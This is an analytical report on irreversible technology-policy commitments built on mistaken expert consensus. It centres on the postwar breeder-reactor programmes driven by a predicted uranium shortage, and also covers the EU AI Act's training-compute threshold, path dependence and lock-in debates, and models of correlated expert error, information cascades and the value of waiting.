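# Irreversible Policy Commitments Based on Mistaken Expert Consensus in Technology Governance

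## The question and the evidence

In the two decades after the Second World War, most industrial countries began to plan their nuclear power around the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, because their experts believed that uranium was scarce. Today, *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that an AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

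Experts predicted an acute uranium shortage before 1990, but it never came. *Nuclear Power and Energy Security* (Lidsky and Miller, 2002) calls the predicted shortage the main justification for the whole reactor strategy. The belief behind the European rule is roughly that a regulator can judge how capable a model is by the amount of computation used to train it. This belief is newer and still disputed, though *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) already rejects its strong form for the most advanced models.

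Both cases raise the same worry about technology policy, which is that a government can bind itself, and its successors, to something its advisers merely happened to agree on. Put as a claim that evidence could support or undermine, the worry is a chain of four links:

1. Experts and officials share a belief about a technology.
2. A government commits itself on the strength of that belief.
3. The belief proves false.
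4. The commitment survives.

Every link in the causal chain has to hold. If officials wanted breeder reactors anyway and used the experts to justify them, the shared belief did not cause the decision, and correcting it earlier would have changed nothing. But Lidsky and Miller think governments would have chosen differently without the predicted uranium shortage, since engineers already knew of reactor designs with advantages in safety and cost. Most of these cases depend on a similar judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

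### The terms

In this report, an expert consensus is a belief held by most of the specialists and officials whom a government consults on a question. This is narrower than a scientific consensus, because the people consulted may be few, may have trained in the same laboratories, and may all rely on one authority. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe the case of lead, where the findings of the leading scientific authority of the 1930s came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure.

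A commitment is a policy decision that makes it harder to choose differently later. Pouring the concrete for new reactors commits a government much more than announcing a target for them. Spending money is usually what makes a decision hard to reverse, but a statute, a contract or another country's response can do so just as well.

Few policies are strictly irreversible. The term is more useful if it covers any policy that a government could undo only at a cost or delay large enough to deter it, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, proposed two measures of it: how long it takes to discover and remedy a mistaken decision, and how much the remedy costs. He also described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government could steer it but knows too little about its harms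 to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, who review his work, note that later writers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, much of which concerns how to keep decisions correctable.

By these measures, the European threshold for AI models is relatively easy to reverse. The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, a decision made under powers the legislators gave it in advance. France and Germany were already pressing for a higher figure in July 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The following April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and the consolidated text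 of 27 July 2026 still gives 10²⁵. This delay doesn't show that the threshold is irreversible, since officials may be slow, may disagree about the new figure, or may want to spare companies repeated changes. From outside, a policy that simply hasn't been changed looks the same as one that would be too disruptive to change, so telling them apart takes some investigation.

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to shape which later choices are available or affordable. Railway gauge is the usual example. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the standard width of 4 feet 8½ inches to the engineer George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the first modern railways. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge ever since. None of the original equipment is still in use, but each replacement had to fit the existing track or wheels, so trains travelling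 at 300 kilometres an hour now run on a width that suited horse-drawn coal carts.

Political scientists use the term "path dependence" more strictly. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, objects that the loose version may mean little more than that history matters. He reserves the term for processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely, and he quotes Margaret Levi's observation that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". The looser sense is a safer starting point for mistaken policies, because a bad decision can close off alternatives without becoming more attractive itself.

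Lock-in is the strong form, in which a choice persists although people know of a better alternative. Economists dispute whether this ever happens. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that staying put is efficient if switching would cost more than it gained, and that otherwise somebody will find a way to profit from switching. They say nobody has demonstrated a case of waste that people could have remedied but did not. Puffert replies that the interesting cases involve imperfect foresight, in which people settled on a path before they knew what the paths were worth. That description closely fits mistaken consensus. A government that keeps an inferior technology because replacing it would cost too much may now be acting sensibly. If so, the damage dates from the original decision, and the lesson is more about how governments enter commitments than how they leave them. However, Liebowitz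 and Margolis's argument is weaker for governments than for firms because it relies on someone being able to profit from correcting the error.

### What makes a commitment hard to undo

Five things can raise the cost of turning back, and a single policy may involve several of them.

- Built plant and materials. Several countries separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in order to start up breeders, and without the breeders, as Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, the plutonium is a disposal problem.
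- Law and contract. In the late 1990s, Lidsky and Miller note, the industry was still honouring contracts for plutonium-bearing fuel that reactor operators did not much like.
- Knowledge that nobody can recall. Once a developer releases an AI model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and withdrawing the original does nothing about the copies.
- Groups that come to depend on the policy. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission's head of reactor development, Milton Shaw, wrote that large industrial commitments to the existing reactor type would make any new system difficult to introduce, even one that promised an economic gain.
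- Reactions of other states. A country that builds missiles to match a rival's imagined arsenal gives the rival a reason to build a real one, and cancelling the first order does not cancel the second.

Some of these obstacles last longer than others. Puffert regards durable equipment on its own as the least interesting kind of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. The obstacles that outlast a generation of machinery are mostly social. Pierson gives several reasons to expect more of them in politics than in markets: political results depend on many people acting together, formal institutions resist change, and those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage. A group that gains from a policy can therefore help write the rules for reconsidering it.

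Some of the difficulty of reversing a decision can be seen in advance. Collingridge listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and he applied them to cases as different as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. All four can bring economies of scale when things go well and become expensive only if the decision was a mistake, so a planner who feels sure of the forecast will see little reason to avoid them. His list suits large physical projects, though, and would not cover a published AI model, which is hard to take back because copying it is quick and cheap.

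None of this makes irreversibility bad in itself. A treaty that either side could drop without consequence would reassure nobody. Waiting to regulate can also be irreversible if a harm that early rules would have prevented becomes permanent.

### False, unreasonable, harmful

Three complaints are easy to confuse: that a belief was false, that it was unreasonable to hold at the time, and that the policy based on it was bad.

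The US intelligence agencies' judgement before the 2003 war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction shows that a judgement can be reasonable and still be wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined the American and British inquiries into that failure in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), and later wrote a book on the subject. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of the book, he found the agencies' reading of Saddam Hussein's motives "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives", and doubted that harder questioning would have changed it much. On this account, the agencies' real failure was to present their conclusion with a certainty that gave policymakers little reason to pause. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* reproduces a passage from the book *Superforecasting* about how people confuse the quality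 of a decision with its outcome. They replace the hard question of whether a decision was good with the easy question of whether it had a good outcome, and believe they have answered the hard one.

Beliefs about AI, including those of critics, can go out of date quickly. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, listed four assumptions that governments had stopped questioning, including that AI development is a race among states, and warned that any such assumption could become "harmful dogma" if its holders refused honest challenge. The warning holds up well. One of his counterpoints to these assumptions, that AI systems could imitate only narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks, was a respectable view in April 2023 but no longer is.

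A policy can also be right for reasons other than those its makers gave. Cochran and colleagues report that some wealthy countries that no longer fear a uranium shortage remain interested in fast reactors, which include plutonium breeders, because these might burn up the longest-lived nuclear waste. That may be a good reason, or it may just be a new justification for an existing programme. The failure of the uranium argument doesn't show which, so someone has to assess the waste argument separately. A true belief can also lead to a foolish policy, for instance when a government spends ten times what is sensible on a real problem.

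The remedy depends on these distinctions. If the experts were unreasonable, better advice might have helped, for example through more independent advisers or a hearing for dissenters. If they were reasonable but unlucky, better advice would have changed nothing, and the only protection was to commit more slowly or in a form that was easier to revise. If the policy was sound on other grounds, its survival is not a failure.

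### What each kind of evidence can test

No single method reaches all four links, and some of the evidence that looks most impressive bears on only one.

| Evidence | What it can test | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether sensible people can agree on an error, and whether a government can have reason to stay with it | Shows what is possible, not how often it happens |
| Archival case histories | Whether officials acted on the belief, and what they did once they doubted it | Papers record the reasons officials gave, which may not be the reasons they had |
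| Comparison between countries | Why the same mistake lasted longer in one place than in another | Few countries, and they influenced each other |
| Cases that governments reversed | Which conditions make survival less likely | Reversed and unreversed policies differ in many ways at once |
| Experiments | Whether individuals cling to a belief or a failing project | Small stakes, short time spans, no ministries |
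| Statistics on policy survival | How long policies usually last | Rarely record whether the belief behind a policy was false |
| Forecast records | Whether experts were wrong, and wrong in the same direction | Cover only questions with a clear answer, and few of them guided a policy |
| Current AI policy | Whether governments now commit themselves on shared beliefs | Nobody yet knows which of the beliefs are false |

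Most of the evidence comes from case histories, and more archival work cannot correct the bias in which cases get written up. Historians write about breeder reactors because the belief failed and the spending was enormous. According to Cochran and colleagues, the governments of the wealthy industrial countries reported spending about $50 billion, in 2007 dollars, on fission and breeder research. Nobody writes a comparable history of a mistaken expert consensus that a ministry quietly dropped after eighteen months. Famous failures can show that a mistaken consensus sometimes leads to an irreversible commitment, but estimating the odds that the next consensus will do the same also requires the cases that ended quietly.

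Comparing countries may partly help, but again the number of cases overstates the strength of the evidence. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and India all set up breeder programmes after the United States did, and Lidsky and Miller describe American loans that recipients could spend only with American nuclear suppliers. Seven governments making the same mistake is much weaker evidence about experts in general if six of them were following the first. The comparison is more informative where such countries later diverged, because they had started from much the same belief.

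It can be hard to tell whether a belief has proved false. Cochran and colleagues state flatly that the assumption of scarce uranium was wrong, yet they record that India and Russia still worried about near-term shortages in 2010, and their report includes a notice that the contributor who wrote its Russian chapter does not share its pessimism about breeders. A commitment can also produce evidence that appears to justify it. Collingridge called one version of this the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build ample capacity in case it does. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand grows and the forecast appears to have been right. A researcher looking for mistaken consensus would pass over such a case, because the records would show an accurate prediction and a prudent investment.

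## Models of shared error and lasting commitment

Economists and statisticians have modelled each stage of a mistaken commitment: how experts come to share an error, when a government should act on their advice, and why it might carry on after the error is discovered. The models come from separate literatures, but the first two stages are connected, because a government that misjudges how independent its experts are will also misjudge how sure it can be when it commits.

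### How fifty experts can amount to two

A ministry that consults many experts hopes that their individual mistakes will cancel out. Suppose that each of N experts estimates the same quantity, such as how much uranium the world's mines could supply, and that each estimate has an error with variance s² (the average squared error). If the errors have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the experts' average is s²/N, and fifty experts are as good as their number suggests. If any two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is instead

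s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

To see why, split each expert's error into a part that everyone shares, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging wears away the private part as N grows and leaves the shared part exactly as it was. Dividing s² by the formula gives the number of independent experts who would do equally well:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For fifty experts and a correlation of 0.5 this is 50/25.5, or just under 2.

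| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 50 experts count as | Limit, however many experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar results for normally distributed errors and found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. This surprised enough people that a later article in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), aimed to explain the result intuitively.

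A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in each expert's error comes from something they have in common. That could be a shared assumption about demand, the same training, or the same data. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with the case of shared data. If every official relies on one authority, r is 1, and there is only one independent opinion, however many people endorse it. The lead limit of the 1930s is close to this extreme.

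The ministry can see only how far the estimates differ, and those differences come entirely from the private parts of the errors, so the shared part stays hidden. If fifty experts each have a typical error of 10 units, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average will typically be off by about 7 units. A statistician who judged its accuracy from the spread of the estimates, in the usual way, would put the error at about 1 unit. The more the experts' errors overlap, the more closely the experts agree, so close agreement is weak evidence of accuracy unless there is some separate reason to think they worked independently.

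Adding one expert whose errors are unrelated to the panel's can improve its accuracy far more than adding many experts who share its errors. Suppose the ministry finds such an outsider, who is no better than the existing experts. If it gives the outsider about a third of the total weight, the panel's accuracy rises from the equivalent of 1.96 independent experts to 2.96. Fifty more insiders would have raised it to 1.98. If the ministry instead takes a simple average of all 51 estimates, as a committee does when it counts every opinion equally, accuracy rises to the equivalent of only 2.04 independent experts.

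In practice nobody knows r. Estimating it requires a record of many past estimates by the same people and their outcomes, and no such record exists for a one-off question like the world's uranium supply. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how little a count of experts proves than for correcting that count.

### When experts copy one another

People who each have good information can also go wrong together if they see what others did but not why. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability p, and sees all earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly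 balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose that signals are 70% accurate and that adopting is in fact the right choice. The first person follows their own signal. The second person can infer that signal from the first person's choice. If their own signal agrees, they follow it, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and they toss a coin. If the first two both adopt, the third person knows that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was, and together these outweigh a single unfavourable signal. The third person therefore adopts whatever their own signal is, so the fourth person learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third. Everyone after them also adopts regardless of their own signal, which is called an information cascade.

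The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two choices:

- Both people rightly adopt with probability 0.595. That is 0.49 for two favourable signals, plus 0.105 for a favourable signal followed by a lucky coin toss.
- Both people wrongly reject with probability 0.195, by the same reasoning.
- They split with probability 0.21. The third person then learns nothing from them and starts afresh.

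Since every split restarts the process, the eventual chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195 divided by 0.79, or 24.7%. It stays at about a quarter however long the queue is, because later people add no information. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others hardly helps. If 21 people instead shared their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong 2.6% of the time.

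The figure of a quarter depends partly on the coin toss. If the second person always trusted their own signal when the evidence was balanced, only two matching signals could start a cascade, and a wrong cascade would form about 16% of the time. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe a related result, in which a slightly overconfident person improves everyone else's decisions because their choice reveals what they know. They also show that under the original rules, people who see only each other's actions get less than half of the possible gain from pooling information, however accurate the signals are.

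A respected leader can make a group less accurate. If the first person's signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%, the second person always defers to the first, and so does everyone after. The whole queue is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without a leader. Some institutions guard against this by having senior members vote last. The review notes that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

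Governments and their advisers only partly fit the model. Scientists publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, and if everyone can see the evidence, people in the model eventually get the right answer. Cascades are more plausible where the evidence is secret or too expensive to check, so that one government sees little more than another's decision. They also depend on coarse choices. On a finely graded scale, each person's choice usually reveals something about their signal, so cascades generally do not form. A ministry would therefore learn more by asking each adviser for a written probability before they confer than by asking them in turn whether to build.

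Cascades and correlated errors call for different remedies. In a cascade, people already have the information needed to get the answer right and only have to disclose it. When errors are correlated, full disclosure would mostly reveal the same evidence fifty times, so the ministry would have to find someone who had studied different evidence.

Cascades also explain lasting mistakes poorly because they break easily. Everyone in a cascade knows that it may rest on only a couple of signals, so a little public evidence can overturn it, even after millions of people have joined. In the 1992 paper's example with signals that are 75% accurate, there is an 81% chance of being in the right cascade by the thousandth person. That chance rises to 98% if a public signal, no better than any one person's private signal, is released ten times on average over those thousand decisions. So a cascade might explain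 how several governments adopted the same bad policy, but unless something else held the policy in place, the first decent contrary evidence should have ended it.

### When it pays to wait

A shared error does limited damage if nobody has yet acted on it irreversibly. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. A planner who preserves the area can still develop it later, but cannot undo development. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to develop than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion about investment decisions that year and called it the irreversibility effect. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the idea for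 firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treated an opportunity to invest as something like a financial option, a right to buy that its owner need not use. Investing uses up the option, so its value is a cost of investing that the usual calculation leaves out.

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and will be worth 220 if uranium turns out to be scarce, and nothing if it does not. The government can build now, or it can wait until the answer is clear and build only if uranium is scarce. The late start would reduce the plant's value from 220 to 190.

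Suppose a fair reading of the evidence puts the probability of real scarcity at 0.6. Building now is worth 0.6 × 220 − 100, or 32 on average, and waiting is worth 0.6 × (190 − 100), or 54. The plant would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because 32 is positive, but waiting is worth 22 more. Waiting avoids wasting 100 in the 40% of cases where there is no scarcity, which saves 40 on average, and gives up 30 in the other 60%, which loses 18 on average.

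Now suppose the experts are overconfident and put the probability of scarcity at 0.9. They then value building now at 98 and waiting at 81, so they recommend building. But the probability is still 0.6, so a government that takes their advice can expect 32, which is 22 less than the 54 it could expect from waiting. The experts' overconfidence causes this loss even though they were right that scarcity was the more likely outcome.

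Waiting and building at once are equally good when the probability that the plant will be needed is 100/130, or about 0.77. More generally, if the plant costs C and delay costs D when the plant is needed, the government should build at once only if that probability is above C/(C + D).

A few correlated experts can push a government past this point. Suppose it starts with even odds and a single report justifies moving to 0.6. If three advisers have all read the report, and the government counts their opinions as three separate pieces of evidence, it will arrive at 0.77 and be just willing to build. With six advisers it will arrive at 0.92. This can happen even if every adviser is honest and understands the report correctly.

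However, whether governments should wait depends on how much value is lost by delaying, so none of this shows that they should generally wait. The table gives the average value of each choice when delay reduces the plant's value by 30, as above, and by 80.

| Probability that scarcity is real | Build now | Wait, delay costs 30 | Wait, delay costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −12 | 36 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 54 | 24 |
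| 0.9 | 98 | 81 | 36 |

When delay costs 80, the advice at 0.6 reverses, because building is worth 32 and waiting 24. The switching point falls to about 0.56. The overconfident consensus does no harm in this case, since it recommends what the government should have done. Too much caution can also cause losses. If delay costs 30 and the true probability is 0.9, a government that believes it is 0.6 will wait and lose 17.

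Much of the argument over an early commitment is therefore about the cost of delay, and estimates of that cost deserve as much scrutiny as the main forecast. The same experts often produce both. Those who expect a shortage also tend to expect it soon, so one mistaken assumption about uranium demand would raise both the estimated probability of a shortage and the estimated cost of delay, and both errors favour building now.

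The example favors waiting by assuming that the delay settles the question. If the delay might not settle it, and the government would then face the same choice again with a plant worth at most 190, the result depends on how likely the delay is to succeed. At a probability of 0.6, waiting beats building only if the delay has a more than 45% chance of settling the question. A short pause may achieve very little when a question will stay open for decades.

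Option value favours the choice that leaves more room to change course. When a harm would be permanent, that choice may be an early rule, because a government can relax it later.

### Why a commitment can outlast its reason

In the example, a government that builds the plant and then learns that uranium is plentiful has lost 100 on a worthless plant and should close it. To explain why a government would keep it open, a model must include something that makes the chosen course more attractive, or harder to leave, over time.

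*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how a market can become locked in to one of two rival technologies. Technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from its use. Suppose that an A-lover's preference for A is worth 2 and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once B leads by more than 20 adopters, even A-lovers choose B, and no one adopts A again. Until one technology is locked in, B's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival. Eventually the lead of one technology becomes large enough to lock it in, and only the order of arrival determines which.

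Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology, that nobody can predict it from preferences and costs alone, that small early accidents do not average out, and that the result becomes rigid. The last matters most for policy. In the numerical version, the subsidy needed to win back A's natural customers grows by 0.1 with every further adoption of B, so a government that could have tipped the contest cheaply at the beginning may find it unaffordable later. If adoption instead made each technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best dam sites, the leader's advantage would keep shrinking and the two would share the market.

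The economic historian Paul David made the same kind of argument from history, starting in 1985 with the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. He argued that a better layout, the Dvorak, lost out because typists trained on the machines that offices owned and offices bought the machines that typists could use. He listed three conditions for this sort of path dependence. The parts of the system have to fit together, a common technique has to become cheaper as more people use it, and the investment has to be hard to reverse. David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) extended the argument from machines to organisations. An organisation needs shared expectations, as well as channels and codes for passing on information. Like durable equipment, these take time to build up and work only if everyone uses the same ones.

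Arthur's model has many small adopters and technologies that nobody owns, and a national energy programme has neither. Pierson carried the argument over to politics by taking the four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified and, following the economic historian Douglass North, finding each of them in public institutions. A large public technology programme has all four:

- Set-up costs. Once a government has paid for the laboratory and the test site, another year of the existing programme looks cheap beside the first year of a different one.
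- Learning. Staff and contractors get better at the design they work on, which makes its rivals look worse than they would with equal practice.
- Coordination. Suppliers, regulators and universities adapt to the programme and to one another, so no single one of them gains by changing alone.
- Adaptive expectations. People try to back whichever option they expect others to back, and their support helps to make the expectation come true.

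Pierson adds a fifth source that has no close parallel in Arthur's markets, the power of those in authority to entrench their own advantage.

He also argues that beliefs can become path dependent. Political life is so complicated that people rely on mental maps, which take effort to acquire and are more useful when colleagues share them. People tend to take in what fits the map and filter out what does not. This helps explain why a shared error can last longer than cascade models suggest. A belief that people merely copied from one another should collapse at the first good counter-evidence, but it will be much harder to dislodge if it has become a profession's working assumption, with courses, careers and planning models that depend on it.

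Pierson's evidence that increasing returns operate in politics is weaker than the theory. He cites Theda Skocpol's research on 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Twenty-six of them were still above that threshold at the end of the 1990s. The figures show that large organisations last, but they don't distinguish those that lasted through positive feedback from those that people kept finding useful.

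### How often does anyone stay locked in?

The main objection to these models comes from Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who doubt that lock-in is common. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a child's habit of parting their hair on the left lasts for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. They call this outcome regrettable but not inefficient in any meaningful sense. Only in the third does a bad outcome persist although people know, or once knew, of a better alternative that they could feasibly reach. They accept that the first two are common, argue that the third should be rare, and complain that writers on path dependence use the plausibility of the milder forms to support the strong one.

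They use an example of Arthur's to show how somebody could profit from correcting the waste. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B would be better for everyone if more than thirty people adopted it. Everyone picks A in turn. But this is third-degree lock-in only if someone knows that B is better in the long run and does nothing about it. The owner of B could subsidise the first customers and recover the money from later ones, just as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new industrial district.

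Their best-known case is the video recorder, where the market did not lock in the early leader. Sony's Betamax came first, in April 1975, and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with tapes that ran for four hours, and within months they were outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Reviewers found little difference in picture quality, and buyers wanted the longer tapes. This history contradicts the popular story that VHS beat a superior rival through luck and an early lead.

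David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that this kind of argument is circular, because it amounts to claiming that markets cannot fail because markets would correct any failure. He also objected to critics' demand that he measure how much the world loses by keeping QWERTY, which would require a model of an economy that never existed. He saw no reason to presume that the present arrangement is close to the best one until somebody shows otherwise. In his view, a good case study needs to show only that several stable paths were once open and that whatever settled the choice had little to do with the consequences that now interest us.

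The charge of circularity has some force. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the expense of organising a switch as a cost like any other, and with costs defined this broadly, almost any arrangement that survives will count as efficient. But meeting David's more modest standard does not show that anyone is worse off. David himself argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. For markets, at least, the sceptics have made a good case that examples of serious, remediable lock-in are rarer than the theory led people to expect.

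Governments are different, because the person who pays for a switch is seldom the person who gains from it. If ending a programme would cost 30 now, in compensation and closures, and save 6 a year for twenty years, the country would come out 90 ahead. But a minister who looks no further than an election in four years sees savings of 24 against a cost of 30, and leaves the programme alone. The next minister faces the same sum and makes the same choice. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010" when an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security. No investor can buy a failing ministry, fix it and keep the proceeds, and no rival ministry can take its customers.

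Politicians sometimes make policies hard to reverse on purpose. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe's argument that those who set up an agency fear that their opponents will one day control it, and so "purposely create structures that even they cannot control". Private interests can do something similar. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, reports a reviewer's observation that some of the people in Puffert's railway history understood the feedback and tried to use it to entrench their own gauge.

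The three degrees are useful for sorting mistaken commitments if a case can move between them. A programme that a government began on a reasonable but false forecast belongs to the second degree. Once officials know that the forecast was wrong and that stopping would save more than it costs, each further year belongs to the third. Historians of a failed programme therefore need to establish when officials first had good reason to doubt the forecast and what stopping then would have cost.

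Pierson also disagrees that the second degree is unimportant. He argues that an error nobody could have foreseen may offer policymakers no lessons, but is still central to explaining how a country came to have its institutions.

Pierson acknowledges in a footnote that governments have one advantage over markets. They can solve the coordination problem by ordering everyone to switch at once, as the British government did with metric measures when no individual firm would have gained by going first. He doubts that governments will often be willing or able to do this where the switch itself is expensive.

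## Uranium scarcity and the breeder reactor

The belief that uranium was scarce began among physicists who had good reason for it. On 26 April 1944 Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and several colleagues from the wartime laboratory in Chicago met to discuss whether nuclear fission could heat and light cities. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) explains that nobody then knew whether there was enough uranium even for a significant number of bombs. The group therefore looked for a reactor that would get as much energy as possible from very little ore. Fermi's colleague Walter Zinn began designing one that summer. After the war Zinn headed the laboratory where the new US Atomic Energy Commission concentrated its reactor work, and he persuaded the Commission to give the breeder high priority.

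The Soviet government started its own breeder programme in November 1949, after the physicist Alexander Leypunsky warned that an expanding nuclear industry would run short of uranium. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter of the 2010 history by Cochran and colleagues, could not learn from the programme's founders whether they had known of a secret paper on breeding that Fermi wrote in April 1944. Even if they had not, their agreement with the Americans that uranium was scarce was weak evidence, because both teams relied on the same limited early knowledge of the world's deposits.

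### Making fuel fast enough

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is fissile, meaning it can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. But when a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays over a few days into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239, which is fissile.

Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some plutonium this way. An ordinary light-water reactor, which uses plain water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons, makes less plutonium than it needs to replace the uranium-235 it uses up. A breeder makes more by keeping the neutrons fast, because a fast neutron that splits a plutonium nucleus releases more new neutrons than any other combination of neutron speed and fuel. On average, one of the new neutrons has to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. If more than one of the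 others turns uranium-238 into plutonium, the stock of fuel grows. Designers therefore give a breeder a small core with more than 20% fissile material, against 4 to 5% in light-water fuel, and surround it with a uranium blanket that catches escaping neutrons. In principle, a breeder can get about a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as a light-water reactor does.

Engineers use the doubling time to measure how quickly breeders can multiply. It is the time a breeder takes to produce a surplus of fuel equal to the amount it needed to start, which is enough to start a second reactor. If a breeder and the plants that process its fuel hold 4 tonnes of plutonium, and the reactor uses up 1 tonne a year and makes 1.2, the yearly surplus is 0.2 tonnes and the doubling time is 20 years. A designer could cut the doubling time to 10 years by having the reactor make 1.4 tonnes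 a year, or by getting the same power from half as much plutonium.

Planners expected the world's reactor fleet to double every decade indefinitely. Breeders with a doubling time of ten years could have fuelled that growth with their own surplus plutonium. With a doubling time of twenty years, 100 breeders would have made enough plutonium in two decades to start another 100, while the forecast called for another 300. The remaining 200 would have needed fuel from mined uranium, which the planners expected to be running out by then.

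This requirement favored the sodium-cooled fast breeder, which Lidsky and Miller explain was the only design with a short enough doubling time, at least in theory. Water was unsuitable as a coolant because its hydrogen slows neutrons. Fast multiplication also required a small core that produced a great deal of heat, which a liquid metal could carry away. Several other breeder designs existed, including one cooled by helium and one with fuel dissolved in molten salt, but engineers expected the molten-salt type to make much less surplus fuel.

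Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. In a breeding core, if sodium is also lost from the centre, for instance through overheating, the power rises and drives out more sodium. Designers can prevent this by flattening the core so that more neutrons leak out, but then the reactor breeds less. Radical design changes can ease this conflict, at a much higher cost. Lidsky and Miller conclude that a breeder apparently cannot breed, be economical and be safe all at once. A planner who had expected slower growth could have accepted a longer doubling time, which would have allowed a wider choice of designs. The growth forecast therefore caused much of the harm, independently of the belief about uranium.

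### Forecasts and funding

The Atomic Energy Commission told the president in 1962 that breeders were essential to the long-term, large-scale use of nuclear energy. By 1967 the sodium-cooled breeder was the Commission's largest civilian power programme, and on 4 June 1971 President Nixon committed the country to a successful demonstration by 1980. The Commission had spent about $1.8 billion on the programme by the end of fiscal year 1974, and the cost for 1975 was $481 million.

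In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that by 2000 the United States would get half its electricity from 400 breeders and 600 light-water reactors. Lidsky and Miller count 103 licensed plants in 1998, all of them light-water reactors. American utilities ordered only 41 reactors after 1973 and later cancelled every one.

Even if Americans had wanted the electricity, the forecast would have been hard to meet. Maize reports in *MIT Report Buries Breeders, Reprocessing* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that a light-water reactor would take 30 years to produce enough plutonium to start one breeder. At that rate, starting 400 breeders would have required 20 years of plutonium from all 600 light-water reactors, minus any plutonium the earliest breeders supplied.

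The commitment also limited what anyone could learn about the alternatives. Milton Shaw's 1969 warning that any new reactor system would be difficult to introduce comes from the foreword to the Commission's own study of breeders with other coolants. He also explained there that the urgent need for breeders had committed the Commission to the sodium design, so that "development funds for competing concepts are limited" and the possible role of those concepts was not yet clear. This reasoning was circular, because engineers could not find out how good the competing designs were without money, and until they did, the Commission had no strong reason to fund them.

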